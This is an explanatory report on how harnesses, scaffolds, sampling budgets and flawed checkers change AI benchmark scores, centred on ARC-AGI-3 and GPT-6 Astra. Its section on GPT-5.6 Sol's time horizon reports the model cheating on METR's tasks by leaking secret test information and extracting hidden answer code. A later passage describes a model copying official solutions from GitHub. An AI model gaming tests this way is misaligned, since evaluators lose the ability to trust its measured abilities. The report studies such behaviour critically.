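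The distinction works well for the cases that prompted it. OpenAI already used retained reasoning and compaction in ChatGPT and Codex, and any developer could turn them on. Symbolica had written its prompts for these games. The rule also excludes a project by Agno in which GPT-5.6 writes a manual for each game as it plays, and other models then use the manuals to play. Although no person wrote the manuals, they still give the other models knowledge of the games that those models didn't discover themselves.

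Part of the wording can't be taken literally, because even ARC Prize's own harness has to contain knowledge of the format to turn boards into text and find the move in the model's reply. Chollet presumably meant knowledge that helps a model win, rather than knowledge that lets it play at all. The distinction is a matter of degree, and Strands and AVO both fall somewhere in the middle.

Claude Code and Codex are harder to classify. They are general products for writing software, available to any customer, but they are also scaffolds rather than API settings, so Chollet's statement doesn't clearly allow or forbid them. The choice of harness has a large effect on the score. Fable 5 scored about 20% in the minimal harness and 58.7% in Claude Code. In March, a Hacker News commenter had complained that using tools always requires a harness and that ARC Prize never defined which harnesses were valid.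 The criticism was fair, and Chollet's answer in July addressed only part of it.

General-purpose software doesn't guarantee a high score. ARC Prize adapted OpenClaw, a general agent, to play the public games with memory and code execution. In May it scored 5.2%, and the run cost $2,912. Newer models running in coding agents scored far higher a few months later, so the model probably matters at least as much as access to tools.

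The line also depends on where the software runs. ARC Prize gives models no tools, but it concedes in its technical report that a model might use tools behind the company's API, where outsiders can't see them. It cites written-out reasoning, which began in outside scaffolds before OpenAI built it into o1. If a company put a loop like Schema's behind its API, offered it to all customers and said it was for general use, ARC Prize would have trouble telling whether the company had built it for ARC-AGI-3. A company could also train a model on thousands of similar games, which would violate the purpose of the rule without a scaffold. The hidden games differ from the public ones, which offers some protection against both practices but can't rule out either.

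A better reason for accepting OpenAI's settings is that a model that keeps its reasoning plays under conditions closer to those of the human testers, who could remember what they were thinking a minute earlier. But the testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, and ARC Prize later gave this as its reason for treating results with code tools as the combined performance of a model and its tools. The same argument applies to Claude Code, Schema, AVO and Strands, whatever their developers built them for, and would also apply to tools behind an API if ARC Prize could detect them.

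ARC Prize kept its minimal harness after the dispute, but in September it also began publishing scores from the Provider Adapter harness. The first model scored this way was GPT-6 Astra, which got 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness and 62.7% with the Standard harness.

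## GPT-6 Astra and the claim of an AGI era

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and ARC Prize published the model's scores the same day. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". ARC Prize explicitly declined to call Astra AGI, despite its 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's claim was vaguer than a statement that Astra was AGI, but readers could easily combine it with the score and conclude that the benchmark had confirmed Astra as AGI.

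### What Brockman said

In the Axios article *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, Fried (2026) reported on the briefing. Brockman personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified. On whether Astra could mark the arrival of AGI, he said, "I think it might be about this model."

Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes an account of the same briefing from the technology site The New Stack. Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel" that the AGI era had begun. When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he didn't say yes, but replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, as it once had in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. He described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

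OpenAI's launch post doesn't call Astra AGI, but it says that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 and quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation as saying that the model had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that OpenAI declared the AGI era based on the 99.9% score. But none of the remarks about AGI that Fried and Siegler quote mention ARC-AGI-3. In Franzen (2026), *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, Brockman seems most excited about Astra's ability to operate ordinary software, which he said OpenAI had wanted since its earliest days.

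Siegler called the announcement flippant. He thought AGI had become a marketing term and that nothing would change overnight. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of AI companies' claims, was more impressed by the model. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he called the model's success on ARC-AGI great but not proof of AGI, and he expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

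Astra was far ahead on ARC-AGI-3, but its results on broader tests make it hard to argue that it was a general breakthrough. On Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks, OpenAI's own launch table lists Astra at 61.2, GPT-5.6 Sol at 60.9 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.7. According to TNW, Artificial Analysis found that Astra had improved on long professional tasks but was worse than Sol at banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. On AutomationBench, a test of professional work, OpenAI's table ranks Astra first, but with a score of only 41.4%.

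### Twelve runs of the same model

ARC Prize tested Astra on the semi-private games at six reasoning-effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before it replies. With the Standard harness, Astra had only its own notes, while the Provider Adapter harness added retained reasoning and compaction.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
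| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

(François Chollet gave the best Standard score as 66% in a post of his own, as TNW noticed, but ARC Prize's published table has 62.7%.)

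Reasoning effort made a large difference with the Standard harness and almost none with the Provider Adapter harness. The best scores with each harness, 62.7% and 99.9% respectively, are 37 points apart but come from different effort levels. At high effort in both harnesses, the difference is 45 points.

The claim of human parity comes from the Provider Adapter run at max effort, which Kamradt's quote in the launch post doesn't mention. In that run, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected AI to keep needing many more moves than people even after it could finish the games. ARC Prize now finds that leading models tend to play a game about as efficiently as people once they work out how it functions, and to get nowhere if they don't.

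Parity with humans applies to the number of moves but not to cost. The 99.9% run cost about $342 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed.

### Why the higher score cost less

The 99.9% run cost $7,281 less than the 62.7% run. The saving was often larger when comparing runs at the same effort level. At high effort, the Provider Adapter run cost less than half as much as the Standard run.

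Part of the reason is that Astra had less to work out again after each move, as with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's July experiment.

A full history also costs more to read than a much shorter summary, because OpenAI charges for input text as well as output. If the Standard harness still had its July limit of 175,000 characters (roughly as many tokens), reading a history of that length cost about $1.75 per move at Astra's price of $10 per million input tokens, ignoring the separate rates for cached text.

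ARC Prize compared token use and speed on the games that Astra solved with both harnesses. These made up 167 of the 480 combinations of 80 public and semi-private games and six effort levels. Across the 167, Astra used 49% fewer tokens in total with the Provider Adapter harness and finished about 3.66 times faster.

That comparison leaves out games in which Astra got stuck while using the Standard harness. The extra moves in those games probably added even more to the cost.

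### Scoring 96.7% with reasoning turned off

With reasoning effort set to none, Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness, 34 points above its best Standard score. ARC Prize doesn't explain this result, so any explanation is partly guesswork.

A model can still reason when its private reasoning is turned off. Astra can write notes in its visible replies, and a game gives it many turns to test ideas and see the results. It may also need less written reasoning than earlier models. OpenAI says in the launch post that Astra can solve problems in fewer written steps than Sol, which is one reason its reasoning is harder to monitor.

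With reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 35.2% in one harness and 96.7% in the other, and memory probably explains most of the difference. If the model did no private reasoning at this setting, the Provider Adapter harness had none to retain, so the gain must have come mainly from how it handled the rest of the history. Summaries would help Astra remember rules from early levels that it needs again on later ones. However, ARC Prize can't confirm that the model did no private reasoning, because it can't see the reasoning state that OpenAI's service keeps.

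Another oddity in the Standard scores is that Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with low effort. Without private reasoning, Astra may have written more of its thinking into its visible replies, which the harness kept. At low effort, some of that thinking may have moved into private reasoning, which the harness discarded. At higher levels, Astra may have reasoned well enough on each move to make up for the loss. But the table has only one run per setting, and ARC Prize hasn't tested this explanation.

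TNW concluded from the 96.7% result that the scaffolding had outperformed the reasoning setting. This is true for these games, but it may not hold for harder tasks, because all the Provider Adapter scores were so close to 100% that more reasoning could hardly have raised them.

### The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's launch table put Astra's 99.9% in the same row as 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. ARC Prize had obtained the two lower scores with its minimal harness. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that it had run Astra with its "responses API harness", which changes two settings to better match real-world use. But it left the 62.7% out of the post, so even readers who found the footnote couldn't tell how much the settings mattered.

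Some coverage was more careful. The launch-day headline of Buntz (2026), *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, gave the lower score first. Franzen warned that the comparison between models wasn't straightforward, and Willison reported both scores and what each had cost. TNW later admitted that its launch coverage had repeated the comparison of 99.9% with 7.8%.

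Ted Sanders, who co-wrote OpenAI's July post about the two settings, conceded on Hacker News that the comparison was "not apples-to-apples". He said OpenAI had no score for Sol under the new conditions, but he expected it would be roughly 30%. Another commenter quoted the same estimate as coming from the launch post, but it wasn't in the post two days later.

Sanders's explanation is partly reasonable, since ARC Prize controls the semi-private games and OpenAI couldn't simply rerun Sol on them. But OpenAI could have made a fair comparison without a new test by putting Astra's 62.7% next to Sol's 7.8%.

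TNW calls 62.7% and 7.8% the like-for-like pair. This is right only if ARC Prize didn't change the Standard harness between July and September, and its post on Astra doesn't say whether it did. Descriptions of the harness differ slightly. OpenAI's account from July says the harness keeps a model's short replies until it drops the oldest messages, while ARC Prize's from September says the model carries its chosen notes "throughout the environment", meaning for the whole game. Both may describe the same software, or ARC Prize may have added notes that remain after old messages are dropped, which would have helped Astra.

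ARC Prize seems to regard the conditions as the same, because the notes on its leaderboard assign every ARC-AGI-3 result to one of the two harnesses. A change in conditions would also have to be very large to explain the gap. If a change had added 22 points to Astra's score, about as much as Sanders thought OpenAI's two settings would add to Sol's, Astra would still have scored about 40% without it. So 62.7% against 7.8% is probably a fair comparison, and certainly much fairer than the one OpenAI published.

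### Did the score come from the harness?

TNW's headline says that the score came from a harness, not the model. Readers can check this claim against the scores for Astra and Sol and Sanders's estimate.

| Model | Standard harness | With retained reasoning and compaction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | roughly 30% (estimate) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The harness alone does not seem to explain the 99.9%. Sol scored only 38.3% even on the easier public games, where OpenAI did test it with both settings.

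The table also shows roughly how much each change contributed to the 92-point increase from 7.8% to 99.9%. Replacing Sol with Astra in the Standard harness adds 55 points, and changing the harness then adds 37. In the opposite order, the harness adds about 22 points and the model about 70. The new model therefore accounts for between 60% and 76% of the increase. These shares are approximate because they depend on an estimate and on a score that can't go above 100%, but the headline is wrong about which change mattered more.

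The harness still had a large effect, perhaps partly because, as ARC Prize found, models either work out a game or get nowhere. If Astra almost understands a game but forgets a rule it learned two levels earlier, it may score close to zero on the remaining levels, whereas remembering the rule may let it finish them all efficiently. A harness that improves memory could therefore add many points without supplying any ideas about how to solve the game.

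Astra also appears to have contributed much of the method. ARC Prize found that it invented its own shorthand for its notes, which were more precise and compact than other models' notes. In one game, a note recorded the turn, the player's coordinates and direction, and that the player was carrying nothing. In another, Astra wrote out the order in which to extend and retract several coloured mechanisms. Marcus, who has argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, found this vindicating, but said nobody yet knew how robust the ability was.

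A near-perfect score alone is weaker evidence about the model, because older models had already achieved one on the public games with much heavier scaffolds. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 first, reran any game that scored below 80 with Claude Fable 5, and kept the higher score. NVIDIA scored 100% with Claude Opus 5. Those scaffolds let the models write and run code, and the games were public, whereas Astra scored 99.9% on hidden games with a harness that mainly improved its memory.

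ARC Prize tried code tools separately by running Astra in the Duke team's PRO-LONG scaffold. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find a route, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols.

TNW's article is more balanced than its headline. It calls the rise from 7.8% to 62.7% an enormous jump and notes that OpenAI wasn't hiding anything, because any developer can use the same features. It then argues that the 99.9% score belongs to an assembled system, while OpenAI sells a model. This distinction seems weak, since OpenAI's customers can buy the model and turn on both features. In December 2024, by contrast, nobody could buy the o3 that ARC Prize had tested.

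### Equal conditions or normal use

ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness to test every company's model under the same conditions. The harness gives a model all the information it needs to solve a game, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve ARC-AGI-3 with this harness. Astra scored 62.7%, so it couldn't do this reliably.

OpenAI had argued in July that a test like this isn't really neutral. OpenAI trains its models to reason privately before they act and keeps that reasoning in the conversation, both during training and in its products, so a harness that deletes the reasoning puts the model in a situation it wasn't trained for. The company said it had seen other public benchmarks produce surprisingly low scores for the same reason, and recommended testing its models with the settings that ChatGPT and Codex use.

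Both arguments are good, but for different purposes. The Provider Adapter score is more useful to a customer choosing a model for long tasks, who will probably use those features. The Standard score is more useful for comparing companies, though models that happen to write good notes do better on it. Writing good notes is a skill one could reasonably expect an AGI to have, but a low score doesn't prove that a model can't learn the games.

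Normal use of Astra is also changing. Every summary of a long session can lose details about what went wrong or how something works, so OpenAI announced in the launch post that Astra can now keep notes in Codex and search its earlier context. OpenAI planned to make this the default within weeks, so some customers would soon be using a different memory system from the one ARC Prize had tested.

ARC Prize called the result a major milestone and Astra a step change, but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Its co-founder Mike Knoop said there wasn't enough evidence yet. When it launched the benchmark, ARC Prize had said that a saturated score wouldn't prove AGI. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same move in the same situation always has the same result, whereas much of the real world is open-ended.

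### Figures that changed after publication

OpenAI's launch post had other problems. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page for Fortune. OpenAI had published the post shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time, then taken it down and put it back with different figures. OpenAI said it couldn't disclose why it had withdrawn the post, but that the reason had nothing to do with the benchmark results.

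The table follows the figures that Forlini reported, and adds those in the post on 5 September.

| Figure | 3 September, 2:23 p.m. | 3 September, about 5:20 p.m. | 4 September, evening | 5 September |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Astra, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% | 87.8% |
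| Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% | 83% |
| Sol, ExploitBench on recent flaws | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |

All five figures had returned to their original values within two days. Some of the changes had made Astra look better against its rivals, but Sol's higher ExploitBench score had reduced Astra's lead, and TNW reports that two of Anthropic's scores on a health benchmark had also gone up.

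OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the model version, scaffold and run. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of what the available models could do. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI said that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch, and suggested that companies should have to say what they changed. The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy criticized this as "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under different conditions until the score improves, and complained that OpenAI didn't say how many questions its hallucination test contained.

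Fable 5.1's score on a test of 41 problems fell from 36 correct answers to 32, then rose to 34 and finally to 36. Ordinary variation doesn't fully explain these changes, because OpenAI's table gives each model's best result, so extra runs could have raised the score but not lowered it. OpenAI must have replaced, removed or regraded a result, or made a mistake in the table, and it didn't specify which in its statement to Forlini.

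The ExploitBench change also shows how much test conditions matter, since the same model scored about twice as high when OpenAI loosened them. OpenAI told Forlini that the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy. In the later version of the post, OpenAI instead attributed the 5.5% to the benchmark's limit of 300 turns, which real customers wouldn't face.

OpenAI gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6% in drafts sent to journalists before the launch, and as 99.9% in the published post. These match ARC Prize's results at max and high effort respectively, so OpenAI seems to have switched to the better of two genuine runs. That follows its usual rule of reporting the highest score, although choosing the best of six runs slightly inflates the result.

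### Newer models under the same conditions

By early December, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with the Provider Adapter harness, which lets each model use its own company's memory features, so no model can beat its score under that condition. With the Standard harness, Claude Fable 5.2 leads Astra by 81.2% to 70.3%, which suggests that Fable is better at playing from its own notes.

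## Experiments that vary only the scaffold or the budget

ARC Prize's comparison of two harnesses is close to a controlled experiment, but it covers only one kind of game. Other researchers have tested the same model in several scaffolds on programming, research and web tasks. Their results range from no detectable difference to a near doubling of the score, and both extremes occurred with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025.

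### Claude Opus 4.5 in and out of Claude Code

CORE-Bench Hard has 45 tasks. In each one, an agent gets the code and data behind a scientific paper and has to reproduce some of its results. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton project that runs many models on the same agent benchmarks, first tested Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent, its own scaffold for this test. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then tried Anthropic's Claude Code instead. The HAL team's post *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* compares the two scaffolds for four models:

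| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Difference in tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% | −4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% | +6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% | +8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% | +16 |

The gain for Opus 4.5 is too large to be luck, but the smaller differences could easily be luck because there were only 45 tasks. The Opus 4.5 run also cost less with Claude Code ($87) than with CORE-Agent ($169), according to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Claude Code* and *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* pages.

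The post's headline figure is 95%, which the team reached after removing one impossible task and correcting the grading of others. The increase from 78% to 95% came from those changes, not from the scaffold. The team rechecked the answers Opus 4.5 gave in Claude Code but published no regraded score for CORE-Agent, so the fair comparison is between the original scores, 42% with CORE-Agent and 78% with Claude Code.

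Opus 4.5 gained less on SWE-bench Pro, where agents fix issues in real software projects and hidden tests grade the fixes. It scored 45.9% in a standardised scaffold called SEAL and 55.4% in Claude Code, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026).

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found no gain at all. It measures a model's "time horizon". People first complete a set of software tasks, and METR records how long they take. It then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, which can be written as

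P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, P(t) is the model's chance of completing it, and b sets how fast that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. It measures how much human work the model can replace. The model usually finishes much faster than a person would.

METR (2026) compared Claude Code with ReAct, a simple loop in which the agent acts, sees the result and acts again. It recalculated both time horizons on many random resamples of the data, and Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of them, almost a tie. For GPT-5, METR also compared OpenAI's Codex with Triframe, a scaffold in which several subagents propose actions, others rate them, and the scaffold carries out the best one. Codex was ahead in only 14.5% of resamples, so it may have been slightly worse, though the difference wasn't statistically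 significant.

The scaffolds may still differ in quality, because METR could have missed a moderate effect. METR (2026) put the horizon of Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. The comparison between scaffolds is somewhat more precise than that interval suggests, because both were tested on the same tasks. METR would have been less likely to miss an effect as large as the one on CORE-Bench.

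METR suspected that it might have given Claude Code too few tokens, but raising the limit from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the estimate. A better explanation may be that companies design these products to be used with a person. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering to do more work, although no user was present.

### Comparisons across several models

Opus 4.5 could be unusual, so it is useful to test more models. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions that require web research, file reading and multi-step reasoning. Each pairing of model and scaffold got three attempts per question. One scaffold was ReAct, another divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third wrote a plan before carrying it out.

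The largest gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 28 percentage points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions. That figure excludes attempts affected by a software bug, and the gap is 14 points if they count as failures. GPT-5.5's scores varied by only 4 points on the easier questions and 6 on the harder ones.

Before collecting any data, Starace predicted that better models would depend less on the scaffold. The results went against this: Opus 4.7 had the largest gap on the harder questions. But the experiment changed more than the scaffold. The ReAct agent had a web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor, so some of the 28 points may come from the tools. Starace also turned off the models' reasoning mode, which may have made a scaffold with an explicit planning step more useful than usual.

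A larger study, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), found much smaller effects. It repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, then ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on the remaining 642. Mini-swe-agent gives the model a single tool for running commands and stops any command after 30 seconds. Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files, and have no such limit.

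| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Largest difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 0.9 points |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 1.7 points |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% | 7.5 points |

Scores this close to 100% leave little room for a scaffold to raise them, but the number of failures still differed widely between scaffolds. Kimi K3 failed 26 tasks in Pi and 15 in OpenCode, while Inkling failed 102 in Pi and 54 in OpenCode. Kimi K3 also used half as many tokens per solved task in Pi as in mini-swe-agent, for almost the same score.

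On the older SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks from Python projects, Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. An earlier review, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), gives a larger gap for DeepSeek R1, which scored 33% with Epoch's tools and 57.6% in a scaffold called Agentless. But DeepSeek reported the higher score itself, so the tester changed along with the scaffold.

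Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores rose significantly in February 2026, when Epoch changed its scaffold, test environments and token limits. Because it changed all three together, it is unclear how much each contributed. In the same month, OpenAI stopped recommending the SWE-bench Verified benchmark because models had increasingly seen its contents in training.

Random variation between runs can also look like a scaffold effect. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) analyses the public SWE-bench leaderboard. For a typical model that appeared in at least two scaffolds, the best and worst scores were 15.6 points apart. Where developers had submitted the same model and scaffold more than once, the typical range was 5.4 points, and in one case it was 23. The problem is worse in small studies. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), switching scaffolds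 changed GPT-4o's score by 27 points on a customer-service test with only 15 tasks. Rerunning Claude Sonnet 4.6 with nothing changed shifted its score by 13 points.

### Whether the model or the scaffold matters more

Researchers have tried to divide the credit, and they disagree. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues used HAL's data on 18 models and concluded that scaffolds account for more of the variation in performance than models do, after adjusting for cost and benchmark. *Coding Agents Have Converged* estimates that the effects of scaffolds span 38 points and those of models 48. Dan and colleagues attribute 2.7% of the variation in success to the model and 0.3% to the scaffold, a ratio of nine to one. (Differences between tasks account for 32%, and nearly all the rest is variation from run to run.)

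These results don't necessarily conflict, because the measured effect of scaffolding depends on which scaffolds are compared, and including a poor one will produce a large effect. Dan and colleagues used three scaffolds that all let a capable model run commands and test its work. The scaffolds in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL; Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) differ far more, since some have instructions for one benchmark while the generalist scaffold is the same on every benchmark. The specialised scaffold did better than the generalist one in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified.

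Gundlach and colleagues' ranking is also limited because most of HAL's specialised scaffolds run on a single benchmark, which makes their effects hard to separate from the benchmark's. The researchers call the work a first pass and had Claude Opus conduct and review the data analysis.

A different scaffold may change which model comes first. In HAL's web browsing tests, Claude models did better in a scaffold called Browser-Use, and OpenAI's models did better in one called SeeAct. A benchmark that uses only one of these scaffolds therefore favours one company's models.

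Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured this across 22 benchmarks with 30,859 runs, most of them from HAL. They define reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from what one wants to rank. Suppose one wants to rank models. Let V be the variation due to lasting differences between models, W the variation due to some models suiting some scaffolds better, and s the number of scaffolds. Even with unlimited tasks, reliability can't exceed

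V / (V + W/s)

If V and W are equal, the limit is 50% with one scaffold and 80% with four. Adding tasks can't raise the limit, because more tasks only measure the same mismatch more precisely.

On HAL's nine benchmarks, reliability ranged from 0.94 to 0.99 for ranking combinations of model and scaffold, but from 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking models. The lowest figure is for Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing test, where even an infinite number of tasks would raise reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153. These estimates are uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, but they suggest that agent leaderboards rank complete systems reliably and are often unreliable for ranking the models inside them.

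### More attempts and longer reasoning

Giving the same model more test-time compute can also change its score. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024) gave models up to 10,000 attempts at a problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. On a subset of SWE-bench, an open DeepSeek model rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, which beat the best single-attempt score at the time, 43%. Across several tests, the share of problems solved rose steadily each time the researchers multiplied the number of attempts. On mathematics problems without an automatic checker, however, the accuracy of answers chosen by majority vote or by a second model stopped improving after a few hundred attempts.

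A steady rise on a logarithmic chart requires about as many problems that the model solves once in 100 tries as once in ten, about as many again that it solves once in 1,000, and so on. Each tenfold increase in attempts then adds a new group of solved problems of about the same size. The curve flattens when these groups get smaller.

On FrontierMath, each doubling of the number of runs added less, both for GPT-5 and for ChatGPT Agent. In Epoch AI's 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent, the share of problems solved at least once rose from 27% with one run to 34% with two, 40% with four, 45% with eight and 49% with all 16. The gain per doubling shrank from about seven points to four.

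A flat curve doesn't prove that the model can't solve the remaining problems. Epoch gives the example of a ten-step problem where the model gets each step right half the time. One attempt succeeds with probability (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024, so the model needs about 709 attempts for an even chance of solving it. With the 132 attempts Epoch gave GPT-5 on each of ten unsolved problems, a model would solve such a problem only 12% of the time.

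Longer reasoning affects accuracy less predictably than more attempts do. Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher reasoning effort in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, and the higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of them. In their abstract, they describe this as higher effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", which overstates the result because it counts ties as reductions. A split of 21 to 15 is about what one would expect if the extra reasoning made no difference. The budgets were also small, with "high" set at 4,096 tokens for Anthropic's models.

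The HAL result is decent evidence that a little more reasoning didn't reliably help 2025 models with agent tasks, but poor evidence that it hurt them. GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score in the Standard harness fell much more, by half, at low effort, though this comes from one run per setting.

Dan and colleagues found that the median failed run generated 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens as the median successful one. Harder tasks take longer and fail more often, so this doesn't show that generating more tokens caused the failures. But it does mean that a larger budget may go mostly to runs that will fail anyway.

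### When the checker accepts wrong answers

Even when a program can check the answers, it may accept wrong ones. Suppose a model writes a correct program 10% of the time, and the tests accept every correct program and one in ten of the wrong ones. Out of 100 programs, 10 are right and pass, 9 are wrong and pass, and 81 fail. The system samples programs until one passes or the attempts run out, and submits the one that passed, if any.

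| Attempts allowed | Submits a right program | Submits a wrong program | Right, if the tests were perfect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 10% |
| 5 | 34% | 31% | 41% |
| 20 | 52% | 47% | 88% |
| 100 | 53% | 47% | almost 100% |

The system can never do better than 10/19, or about 53%, because that is the share of passing programs that are right. If p is the chance of a correct program and f is the chance that a wrong one passes, the limit is

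p / (p + (1 − p)f)

A model that is right 60% of the time with a single attempt therefore beats this system, no matter how many attempts the system gets.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) made this argument in *Inference Scaling fLaws* and tested it on short programming problems. They compared a benchmark's ordinary tests with a stricter set and found that weaker models produced more programs that passed the ordinary tests but failed the stricter ones. When wrong submissions were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free. Extra attempts go mainly to problems that are hard for the model, and a program that passes the ordinary tests on those problems is more likely to be wrong.

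Larger software tests have similar gaps. Dan and colleagues discarded 33 SWE-bench Pro tasks because the tests checked too little. One task required a cache, and its tests accepted a version that stored nothing and reported failure on every lookup. METR (2026) had four maintainers of three software projects review AI-written fixes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, and found that many wouldn't be good enough to merge. Maintainers may reject working code for reasons such as style, so the rejected fixes aren't necessarily all wrong.

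### GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon

A model can also exploit the checker deliberately. When METR measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, it detected more cheating than for any other public model it had tested in its ReAct scaffold. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

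| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not published |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although the model and its answers are the same in each row. Estimates of a horizon this long depend on a few very long tasks, and METR had no data for several of them after discarding the attempts that involved cheating. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust.

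Counting cheating as success is too generous, but counting it as failure may be too harsh, because a model can cheat on a task it could have solved honestly. While repairing SWE-bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied the official solution from GitHub on 351 tasks it had solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them. If Sol could also have solved some of the tasks it cheated on, its true horizon was longer than 11.3 hours, but the two tests are too different to say by how much.

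METR also thinks the scaffold's prompts and the task wording can affect how often a model cheats. If so, a scaffold could change a measured time horizon a lot without making the model better at the tasks. METR judged that Sol wasn't far beyond existing models, based on OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend.

### What predicts a large scaffold effect

Lost memory is the best-supported explanation for why scaffolds affect scores. OpenAI's two memory settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. But Epoch notes that on SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI reported a gain of at most 3% from using the interface that offers these settings. A plausible but untested reason for the difference is that a code repository preserves the work done so far, while a game board doesn't show what the player has figured out.

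*Large Language Monkeys* showed that repeated sampling helps more when answers can be checked. It is less clear whether checkable answers also increase the benefit of a better scaffold, because many models now check their own work. With the scaffold held constant, each of Dan and colleagues' three models had roughly double the odds of solving a task if it tested its code after the last edit. A better scaffold may therefore matter most when the one it is compared with doesn't let the model check its work, but this is conjecture.

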